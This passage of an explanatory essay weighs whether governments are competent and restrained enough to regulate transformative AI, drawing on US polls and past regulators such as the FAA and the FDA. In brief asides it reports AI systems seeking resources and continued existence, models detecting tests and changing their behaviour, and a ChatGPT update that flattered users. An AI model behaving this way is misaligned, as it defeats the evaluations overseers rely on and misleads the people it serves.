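# Can governments be trusted to regulate transformative AI, and is regulation worth having if they cannot?

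## What does it mean to trust a government with transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition leaves open how such a system would work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, treats it as a real possibility within ten years. An older, overlapping term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines a system by its abilities rather than its effects. An AGI would perform at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks new to it.

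The companies closest to building either are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Regulation here means binding rules backed by a public authority. California and New York, for instance, have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without breaking any law. Choi Won-jin (2026), in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*, reported for the Korean news agency Newspim that President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September 2026 and secured a voluntary commitment to self-regulation in place of legal rules.

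The case for involving a public authority starts from the fear of catastrophe. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the early literature, uses "catastrophic" for serious damage on a global scale with ten million deaths or more, and describes two routes to it. In the gradual route, firms and governments hand over more and more decisions because machines make them faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer replace the machines even when they misbehave. In the abrupt route, a system that copies itself easily or improves its own software gains overwhelming power within a few years or less, which leaves little time to correct mistakes. Neither route requires a malicious machine. More resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to seek both. Moral philosophers have also not produced a formal statement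 of human values that a designer could safely build in.

Some of the writers whom Sotala and Yampolskiy review think superintelligent machines are impossible, and others see no reason why a machine would turn against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves are not confident about when, or whether, AGI will arrive this century. But they note that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe, because a careful developer cannot protect people from a careless one. Safety therefore depends on something that reaches nearly all developers, and a public authority is the obvious candidate.

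### Competence, motive and restraint

A person who says "I don't trust the government with this" may doubt its competence, its motives or its restraint. Officials might be unable to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. They might be able to tell, but act for an industry, a party or themselves instead of the public. Or they might use powers granted for AI safety for other purposes. An institution can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

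For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Winter and Bullock attribute these errors to the difficulty people and institutions have with exponential trends, not to bad faith. If they are right, the agency could be trusted on motive but not on competence. Governments regulating AI could make similar mistakes, because AI performance also improves exponentially by some measures, and even the people who build a system may not know at first what it can do.

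Competent officials can still be untrustworthy because of their motives. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them, even for decades after penicillin had become the standard cure. The doctors understood the disease but did not act in the men's interests.

A government can have technical skill and a public purpose but still lack restraint. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. It had the skill to do so, and its purpose was to prevent terrorism, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

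The distinction between competence and restraint matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Hiring good engineers makes a regulator more competent but doesn't change whom it serves. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal authority, so that they can respond well if regulation proves necessary. That is a nearly complete answer for someone worried about competence, but someone worried about restraint may see a better-informed government with more flexible powers as the problem.

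Being trusted is also different from deserving trust, which depends on facts about an institution that people may misjudge in either direction. Being trusted still has some value of its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that rules work badly when the developers who must follow them think the danger is overblown and the rules are a nuisance, because such developers will do only what the rules literally require. A regulator that deserves trust could therefore fail partly because people don't trust it. But popularity cannot make up for poor judgement, and opinion polls measure only whether people trust a regulator.

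### What the public thinks

For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. They found that 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fewer, 59%, had this little confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

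The breakdown by party shows that such figures only loosely reflect the quality of an institution. The share without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and Republican leaners, but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. The government can hardly have become both better and worse at regulating AI in two years. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, which is the most likely explanation for most of the change, though some respondents may also have judged actual policy by different standards.

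The wording of poll questions also matters. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California poll of 2,980 Americans from October 2026 in which 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is in society's best interest, against 59% for the national government. This does not contradict the Pew result, because the question concerned the development of data centres, not the safety of AI models, and the figures count only people with no trust at all. The two polls' questions also differ too much to establish that Americans think their government less able than the companies but better intentioned, even though "effectively" refers to competence and "society's best interest" to motive.

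People support regulating AI despite their low confidence in government. In the same October poll, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Yet about eight in ten respondents to the same poll called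 it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

People may be comparing the government with AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 74%, as Choi reported, said they did not trust those companies' leaders. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

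Or they may have a different kind of regulator in mind. Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the options. But independent experts can only advise unless a public authority gives them the power to stop people, so the most popular choice still depends on government. All of these polls covered only the United States.

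### Where the debate came from

Proposals to regulate AGI are older than some of the companies that might now build it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. When Sotala and Yampolskiy collected these proposals, they thought regulation was unlikely in the near future, and mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. The proposals differ mainly in whom the public would have to trust, and for what.

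James Hughes, a sociologist, wanted state agencies to oversee AGI as they had overseen earlier technologies, alongside international cooperation. His proposal is only as strong as those agencies' record. Yampolskiy, in earlier work, had suggested review boards like the ones that vet medical and social research at universities. A board would identify research that bore on AGI and restrict it through supervision, funding limits or even a complete ban, while encouraging safety research. Congress made such boards compulsory for much federally funded research on human subjects in 1974, after the Tuskegee study had become public. They were a response to researchers who were competent but badly motivated. A board of that kind can catch a project that its own members recognise as wrong, but it is unclear whether it could recognise a dangerous line of AI research.

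Richard Posner, a US federal judge, proposed a law under which a federal catastrophic risks assessment board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Trust in this board would depend almost entirely on its competence, because it would have to estimate, before the work began, the chance of an event that nobody has a track record of predicting.

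The most detailed scheme in the survey is Grant Wilson's. He recommended a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other line of research. If they agreed that there was, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, ways to monitor the abuse of dangerous technologies, and a mechanism to oversee scientific publications. Experts would judge the risk but states would enforce the restrictions, so the scheme would still depend on states' motives. A state that expected to gain from AGI would have to act against its own interest when the experts told it to.

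Some writers wanted no such bodies. John McGinnis, a law professor, argued that governments should fund research into safe AGI instead of regulating.

Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that legislation tends to lag behind technology, that nobody has drawn a clear line between AGI and narrower systems, and that a single country that refused to cooperate might undo the efforts of all the others. Late in their list of obstacles, they concede that they had so far assumed effective regulation in the common interest of humanity, whereas lobbying and interest groups strongly affect real legislation. They give this point two sentences and conclude that it makes the success of regulation uncertain.

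Sotala and Yampolskiy still support regulation. They note that countries have brought many technologies under international rules before, and they fear the alternative, an arms race, more than regulation. In such a race, each developer can reason that if it does not take a given risk, a rival will first, so more competitors mean more danger for everyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider this one of the worst possible scenarios and think even people sceptical about regulation should want to avoid it. They leave open which kind of regulation would work best.

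This argument's strength is that it can hold even if governments deserve little trust, since it requires only that a flawed regulator be better than an unrestrained race. But the conclusion follows only if regulation actually slows the race, and the survey also raises the worry that limits in one country could give other countries a reason to speed up. If a regulator were too weak to restrain anyone, the race would continue and the world would also bear the burdens of regulation.

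Proposals have since gone well beyond review boards and treaties. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* covers licensing regimes, temporary and permanent pauses, controls on the inputs to AI, and new national and international institutions. Winter and Bullock add that governments will eventually get involved in a technology with major military uses, whatever anyone thinks of them, and that a government that has not prepared may then regulate harshly and badly. The early writers did not press this point. If it is right, distrust of governments is more a reason to care how they regulate than to hope they stay out.

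Whether the 2015 verdict still holds depends on three questions. The first is whether a public body can judge how dangerous an AI system is and would act on that judgement for the public. The second is whether a government could serve as a fallback regulator, able to stop or delay a dangerous system if safety research has not yet found a way to make it safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy regarded that research as the primary solution and regulation as something that might help a little. The third is whether a government can enforce rules on AI without mass surveillance, the routine collection of information on whole populations without individual suspicion. Some early writers considered such surveillance because rules on AGI would have to reach every developer in the world.

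## Are governments poor at judging technical risk?

The doubt about competence is really a chain of claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. In order, they are:

1. Developers know far more about their systems than officials do.
2. Public agencies cannot pay enough to hire the people who could close that gap.
3. AI changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules.
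4. When officials try to get ahead of a technology, they forecast it badly.
5. Wrong rules are hard to undo.
6. Regulation of transformative AI will therefore probably miss the danger or do harm of its own.

Even if the first five claims are true, the conclusion also depends on assuming that a regulator can be useful only if it predicts where AI is going, and that whoever decides in the regulator's absence would decide better.

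### McGinnis and Thierer

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, gave an early version of the argument. He wanted the US government to support "friendly AI", meaning machines with human-like cognitive capacity that would not decide on their own to harm people. But he thought the government "lacks the knowledge to issue a set of clear requirements". He also doubted that it could offer a prize, because it had no clear definition of the finished product. He proposed instead that the government fund friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

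This plan relies on more technical judgement than it first appears to. The panels would have to tell good safeguards from bad ones, and if they can do that for a funding agency, they could presumably do it for a regulator. McGinnis himself suggests in a footnote that the regulatory process should make more use of peer review for technical questions that bureaucratic mandates cannot capture. But mistakes in regulation have wider consequences, because a wrong standard applies to everyone, while a bad funding decision only wastes a grant.

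McGinnis also raised an objection that would apply even to a perfectly competent regulator. Rival states want AI for their armies, and he thought nobody could verify an agreement to hold back. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities and relatively few technologies, but many routes might lead to AI, and he wrote that research on it "can be done in a garage". He therefore doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents. His argument is now much weaker for the most capable systems. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout between 2025 and 2032. Officials can find construction on that scale even if they understand little about the systems trained there.

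McGinnis could recommend research alone because he expected it to succeed. He thought the main danger was that machines would be indifferent to human welfare, and that programmers could fix this by making them weigh human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who considered those values very hard to specify, listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses.

Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends what he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *Weekend Interview* describes this as the idea that society thrives when innovators can create things without prior approval. Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term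 threat, and that targeted laws should handle specific abuses.

Thierer does not oppose all legislation. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he asked Congress for a clear national policy framework for AI, so that the country would be ready to "win the computational revolution". In other testimony, he said that Europe had "decimated" its digital technology sector with over-regulation and warned that US states were heading the same way. But regulation is only one possible explanation for Europe's weakness. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi also criticised regulatory burdens, but he put much of the blame on fragmented markets and a shortage of capital for young companies.

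In September 2026, Thierer and Thielman criticized a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development for an indeterminate time, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They object mainly to the power this would give the government over technology and speech. Better-qualified officials would not resolve that objection, which is about whether the government would use its power with restraint.

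Thierer's test also requires competent officials, because somebody has to decide when a threat has become concrete and near-term. If AI improves exponentially, the time between a speculative threat and an actual one may be short. Winter and Bullock argue that support for the permissionless approach usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone, after all, would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons without permission. If Winter and Bullock are right, much of the disagreement about regulation comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

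McGinnis and Thierer also appeal to competition with other countries. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that dismantling safety oversight to win a race does not make a country secure, and that AI's security problems require stronger regulation. This dispute is about what rivals would do, so agreement on how competent regulators are would not settle it.

### What officials know and whom they can hire

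AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and this gap, called information asymmetry, has grown. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that about five years earlier, companies had published most of their research, so outside researchers broadly understood how the most advanced systems worked and could check them for safety (openparliament.ca). He said companies now released very little, and complained that nobody required independent oversight. Some places are starting to require it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

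Trade secrecy is a legal problem that a law can solve by forcing disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. But COMPAS is a simple statistical model that predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access.

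Technical risk is harder to judge in frontier AI. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy and changed their behaviour. He argues that full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and training logs would not solve this problem. But developers face it too, so their advantage over the regulator is smaller than it looks.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a broader argument, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the vast, local and changing information that good detailed rules require. The argument is persuasive for rules about how every hospital, school or shop may use AI, but weaker for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because a handful of companies hold most of the relevant information and a law can require them to hand it over.

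An agency still needs people who can understand what it receives. Krueger told the committee that companies have much more talent partly because they pay much higher salaries, funded by investors hoping for AGI. He thought the imbalance would take a long time to correct. The top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale in 2025 was $195,200. That June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people get such offers, but even much smaller ones are far beyond what an agency can pay.

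An agency can sometimes judge a company's work even when the company has more expertise. Tax inspectors earn less than the lawyers who advise large corporations, but they can do their job because the law makes taxpayers keep records and answer questions. Krueger would start in a similar way, by regulating AI companies more seriously and holding them accountable before the government has caught up in expertise. The comparison is limited because tax law tells an inspector what a correct return looks like, and nobody can yet say what a safe frontier model looks like. A regulator none of whose staff had ever trained one would depend on companies to interpret their own evidence.

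Ramzanali and Lenhart complain that recent US state laws and federal actions treat AI policy as an addition to a coherent system, run by a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, when no such system exists. They want Congress to create an expert agency. The second premise is therefore mostly true today, but governments could build something better at a cost that is small compared with the companies' spending.

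### Speed and second thoughts

Technology tends to change faster than laws and agencies can adapt, which scholars call the pacing problem. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to add such rules while still negotiating the text. Rost notes that the technical standards meant to make the Act's requirements precise have also been late, and that backstop deadlines now extend to the end of 2027.

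Waiting doesn't solve the problem. Skladany writes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that lawmakers who act too early may discourage discovery, while those who wait too long may find that the technology is already harming society and has created billionaires ready to influence the rules. Winter and Bullock add that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

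Rules can allow for some change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can agree with makers of AI medical devices on a range of permitted modifications, and only changes outside that range need a new review. This works when the regulator can describe the likely changes, which is much easier for a program that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model.

Governments can also move quickly when they already have the legal power. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic had to suspend access to its newest models after the US Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential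 regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. The episode shows that a government can keep pace with the technology, but it doesn't show that the government acted well.

The June episode also casts doubt on the premise that wrong rules are hard to undo, as do two other cases in which officials removed or delayed AI rules soon after making them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the safety requirements that President Biden had set by executive order in 2023, and the EU has postponed key obligations of its AI Act.

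Critics have better evidence from statutes and formal agency rules. Dickinson discusses "ossification", in which the procedures for changing rules become so burdensome that agencies leave outdated rules in place. Winter and Bullock also expect regulatory regimes to be harder to change than people assume. They suspect that excessive regulation of nuclear energy caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear power could have prevented.

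The legal form of a rule therefore largely determines how hard a mistake is to correct, and no form is ideal. An executive order is easy to cancel whether it is right or wrong. Leaving a technology unregulated may also be irreversible if the result is a catastrophe.

### Four misjudgements

Critics' strongest claim concerns forecasting. The four cases below are often, or could easily be, used to support it.

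**Home taping.** In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to stop people from making endless perfect copies of digital music. The Act required digital recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Makers of recorders and blank media also had to pay royalties. Congress had identified a real problem, but the Act covered only devices designed or marketed primarily for copying music. Personal computers were exempt because they have many other uses, and they soon became the main way to copy music. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. Winter and Bullock contrast the law with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight.

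**Solar power.** The International Energy Agency has repeatedly underestimated solar growth, which shows how quickly a small error compounds. An industry that grows by 25% a year is about nine times as large after ten years, so a projection of no growth would by then be badly wrong. The agency has said that its main scenarios describe what would happen under existing or announced policies and are not forecasts. It also doesn't regulate anything, so the case is only indirect evidence about regulators.

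**COVID-19.** Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed the disease as less prevalent than influenza. This was true at the time but misleading, because if cases double every three days, a hundred become about a hundred thousand in a month. Officials also made it harder to count cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, sent laboratories faulty test kits in February, and federal rules kept most laboratories from using their own until the end of that month. Yet some officials judged the situation correctly. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the same agency, told the public that the virus would spread in American communities and that the question was when.

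**California's cutoff.** In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. The drafters wanted to spare small companies and universities, and assumed that dangerous models would be expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones, and reported that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million.

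That figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, so the true cost was much higher. But V3 would still have been far below the bill's computing threshold. A state agency could have changed that threshold from 2027, whereas the bill fixed the $100 million threshold except for inflation. It is less clear whether the bill would have missed a *dangerous* model, since nobody has shown that V3 could cause the mass casualties or enormous damage the bill was meant to prevent. Newsom had already warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

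These four cases were selected because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often governments are wrong, but they do show a pattern. With solar power, COVID-19 and DeepSeek, people underestimated how fast something would grow, spread or become cheap. That supports the claim that regulators will miss a danger, but it is a strange reason for them to wait. If officials tend to notice exponential change too late, they should prepare earlier than seems necessary and avoid tying a rule to one machine or one price. Only the testing rules of February 2020 clearly did harm by being too restrictive.

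Dickinson offers a longer history of overreaction. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT and includes panics about novels, comic books, radio and video games. Most of his examples are media, however, which rarely cause deaths. A history of hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol would suggest instead that governments act decades too late.

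### Compared with whom?

People outside government also forecast AI badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score. A forecast can be reasonable even if an event it rated unlikely happens, but these forecasters, like the others, expected slower progress than occurred.

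Critics of regulation have also been surprised. Thierer (2025), one of the best-known opponents of laws like SB 1047, told a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up with the United States in AI. The drafters of SB 1047 had not foreseen this either.

Developers misjudge even their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses, then withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because automated tests and trial users' reactions looked good. A regulator with the same data might have made the same mistake. Still, OpenAI made it despite having all the advantages in knowledge and pay described in the argument against regulators.

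Better knowledge also isn't enough if the decision-maker's interests differ from the public's. Suppose a company would gain a tenth of a new system's total benefits but bear only a thousandth of the damage from a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it owns. If it considered only its own gains and losses, it would act as if the risk were a hundred times smaller than it is. A regulator that weighed everyone's gains and losses could overestimate or underestimate the risk tenfold and still come closer to the right decision.

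The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused while it still gained only a tenth of the benefits, it would be ten times too cautious. This is roughly why permissionless innovation works well for ordinary products, whose makers can pay for the damage they do, but fails for harms larger than any company's assets. The example also assumes that the regulator weighs everyone's interests, which even a competent regulator might not do.

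Dickinson would rather rely on the courts. He thinks that general laws on injury, contract and crime, which judges adapt case by case, can govern new technologies better than special statutes. Judges don't have to forecast, because they rule on events that have already happened. But ruling after the fact is a problem for catastrophic risks, because no defendant could compensate for millions of deaths.

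Courts also lack technical information. When a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's secret method. It let judges keep using the program, with written warnings, as long as the program did not determine the sentence. An expert agency with the power to inspect the program would have known more about how it worked.

### Making the developer prove safety

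A regulator could avoid much of the forecasting problem by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Officials would then evaluate evidence about an existing system instead of guessing what companies will build in five years. Developers would also have a reason to reveal what they know, because they could not release the system without that evidence. Medicines regulators work this way. The same approach could be applied to AI through a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

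It is hard to decide what would count as proof. Rost compares AI with nuclear material, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check in civilian facilities. They can count centrifuges, measure the proportions of isotopes and detect traces of fissile material without being as capable as the people who run the plant. Rost finds "no equivalent" for AI capabilities. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, since a different prompt, better tools or more time might have changed the result.

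Regulators approve medicines on statistical evidence, although drug trials cannot prove that a drug is completely safe either. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might detect that it is being tested and act differently. If it does, good test results may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards, however many tests the developer runs.

Shifting the burden of proof makes forecasting less important, but the regulator must still decide how much evidence to require. If it demands proof that a dangerous capability is absent, no frontier model could pass, and the rule would amount to a ban. Winter and Bullock criticise the strictest form of the precautionary principle because it would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. If the regulator accepts less than proof, officials must judge how much evidence is enough, which requires the technical expertise that critics say they lack.

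Rost may overstate the contrast with nuclear material. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity and computing power without understanding the model, though DeepSeek's V3 shows that these quantities are only a rough guide to what a model can do. Rost also treats his wider comparison as a set of hypotheses. He made all the ratings himself. The most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest oversight, so he cannot tell whether capability or poor institutional design caused the problems.

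If he is right that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, a regulator has firmer grounds for stopping a system than for certifying it as safe. Officials do not need a forecast or a complete theory of how a model works to block one that has helped a tester design a weapon. They would still miss dangers that no test revealed, and a company could wrongly present the lack of a ban as a sign that its model is safe.

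## How well did regulators of earlier dangerous technologies do?

Officials have often had to regulate technologies that they understood less well than the makers did. They can be too lax and allow something that does more harm than good, or too strict and block or burden something that would have done more good than harm. Sceptics who say that AI regulation will probably miss the danger or do harm of its own are predicting one of these errors.

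Commercial aviation, medicines, genetic engineering, nuclear power and banking offer examples of both, and some successes. Because these cases were picked for being famous, they can't show how often regulators succeed, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the regulator. They are more useful for learning which conditions helped officials judge well, and whether AI regulators would have the same conditions.

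### Aircraft

An aviation regulator must decide whether a new aircraft design is safe enough before it carries passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each design and then each finished aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as an independent agency that Congress charged with establishing the cause of every civil aviation accident in the country.

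Aviation's long-run safety record is excellent. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra counted one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (MIT News, *Study*). The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every decade. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), still counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board.

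It is uncertain how much of this regulators achieved. Barnett credits the FAA and the NTSB along with better technology and training, but his study measured results and did not test what caused them. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, because customers notice them. The group of countries with the worst safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the group with the best, but the researchers sorted countries by those records, so a gap was inevitable whatever regulators did. The worst group's total also includes two crashes of an aircraft that American officials had approved.

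The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led it to force two aircraft into dives, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had to judge whether pilots could cope if MCAS went wrong, and Boeing had evidence that they might not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew of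 the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

Boeing had reasons to play down MCAS. Its staff planned in 2013 to present the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and more pilot training. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

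Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max certification work to Boeing by 2016. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the process did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until people had died. The House report uses harsher language because Democratic staff wrote it, but the inspector general's nonpartisan audit supports its central complaint.

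The FAA knew the 737 MAX was dangerous before the second crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. Their superiors let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the agency said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. Three months later 157 people died in the crash in Ethiopia. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

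The FAA then took back some of the work. HSToday reports that the agency checked the design changes itself when it recertified the aircraft in 2020. It had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. According to FAA (2026), the FAA and Boeing issued these certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025, and the FAA found comparable production quality whoever issued them. It returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. Few regulators test their own delegation so directly, but this test concerned whether the factory built each aircraft properly, whereas MCAS was a design flaw.

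### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in at least 10,000 babies. Many died soon after birth.

In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month before. The law then required proof of safety but not of effectiveness, and a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly while Merrell complained to her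 superiors. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She reasoned that such a drug might also harm a fetus and asked Merrell for evidence that it didn't, which the company did not have. In November doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with the malformations, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

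The FDA did not approve thalidomide, but it still counted 17 children born in the United States who were harmed by the drug. Some of their mothers had obtained it abroad and others through Merrell, which had sent more than two million tablets to American doctors for what it called clinical trials. The FDA had weak control over such trials, so it only partly succeeded in protecting patients. The case is still unusually good evidence of what a regulator's decision was worth, because several other rich countries let companies sell the drug at the same time.

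Kelsey did not predict the malformations, and scientists did not identify the protein through which thalidomide causes them until 2010. She needed enough training to see that the company's evidence was poor, and a law that kept the drug off the market while she waited for better evidence. The FDA had only about a dozen doctors reviewing new drugs. Luck also played a part, since a quicker or more trusting reviewer might have approved the drug months before the warning about nerve damage appeared.

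In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half since the change, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, documented how much later many drugs arrived in the United States than in Britain. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year.

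Practolol turned out to damage the eyes and abdomen of some patients, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell's argument could still hold, because related drugs without this side effect saved many lives and the United States was slow to approve some of their uses too. But practolol shows why estimates of deaths from delay need caution, since they usually assume that the delayed drug was as good as it looked at the time. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved within a decade.

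### Recombinant DNA

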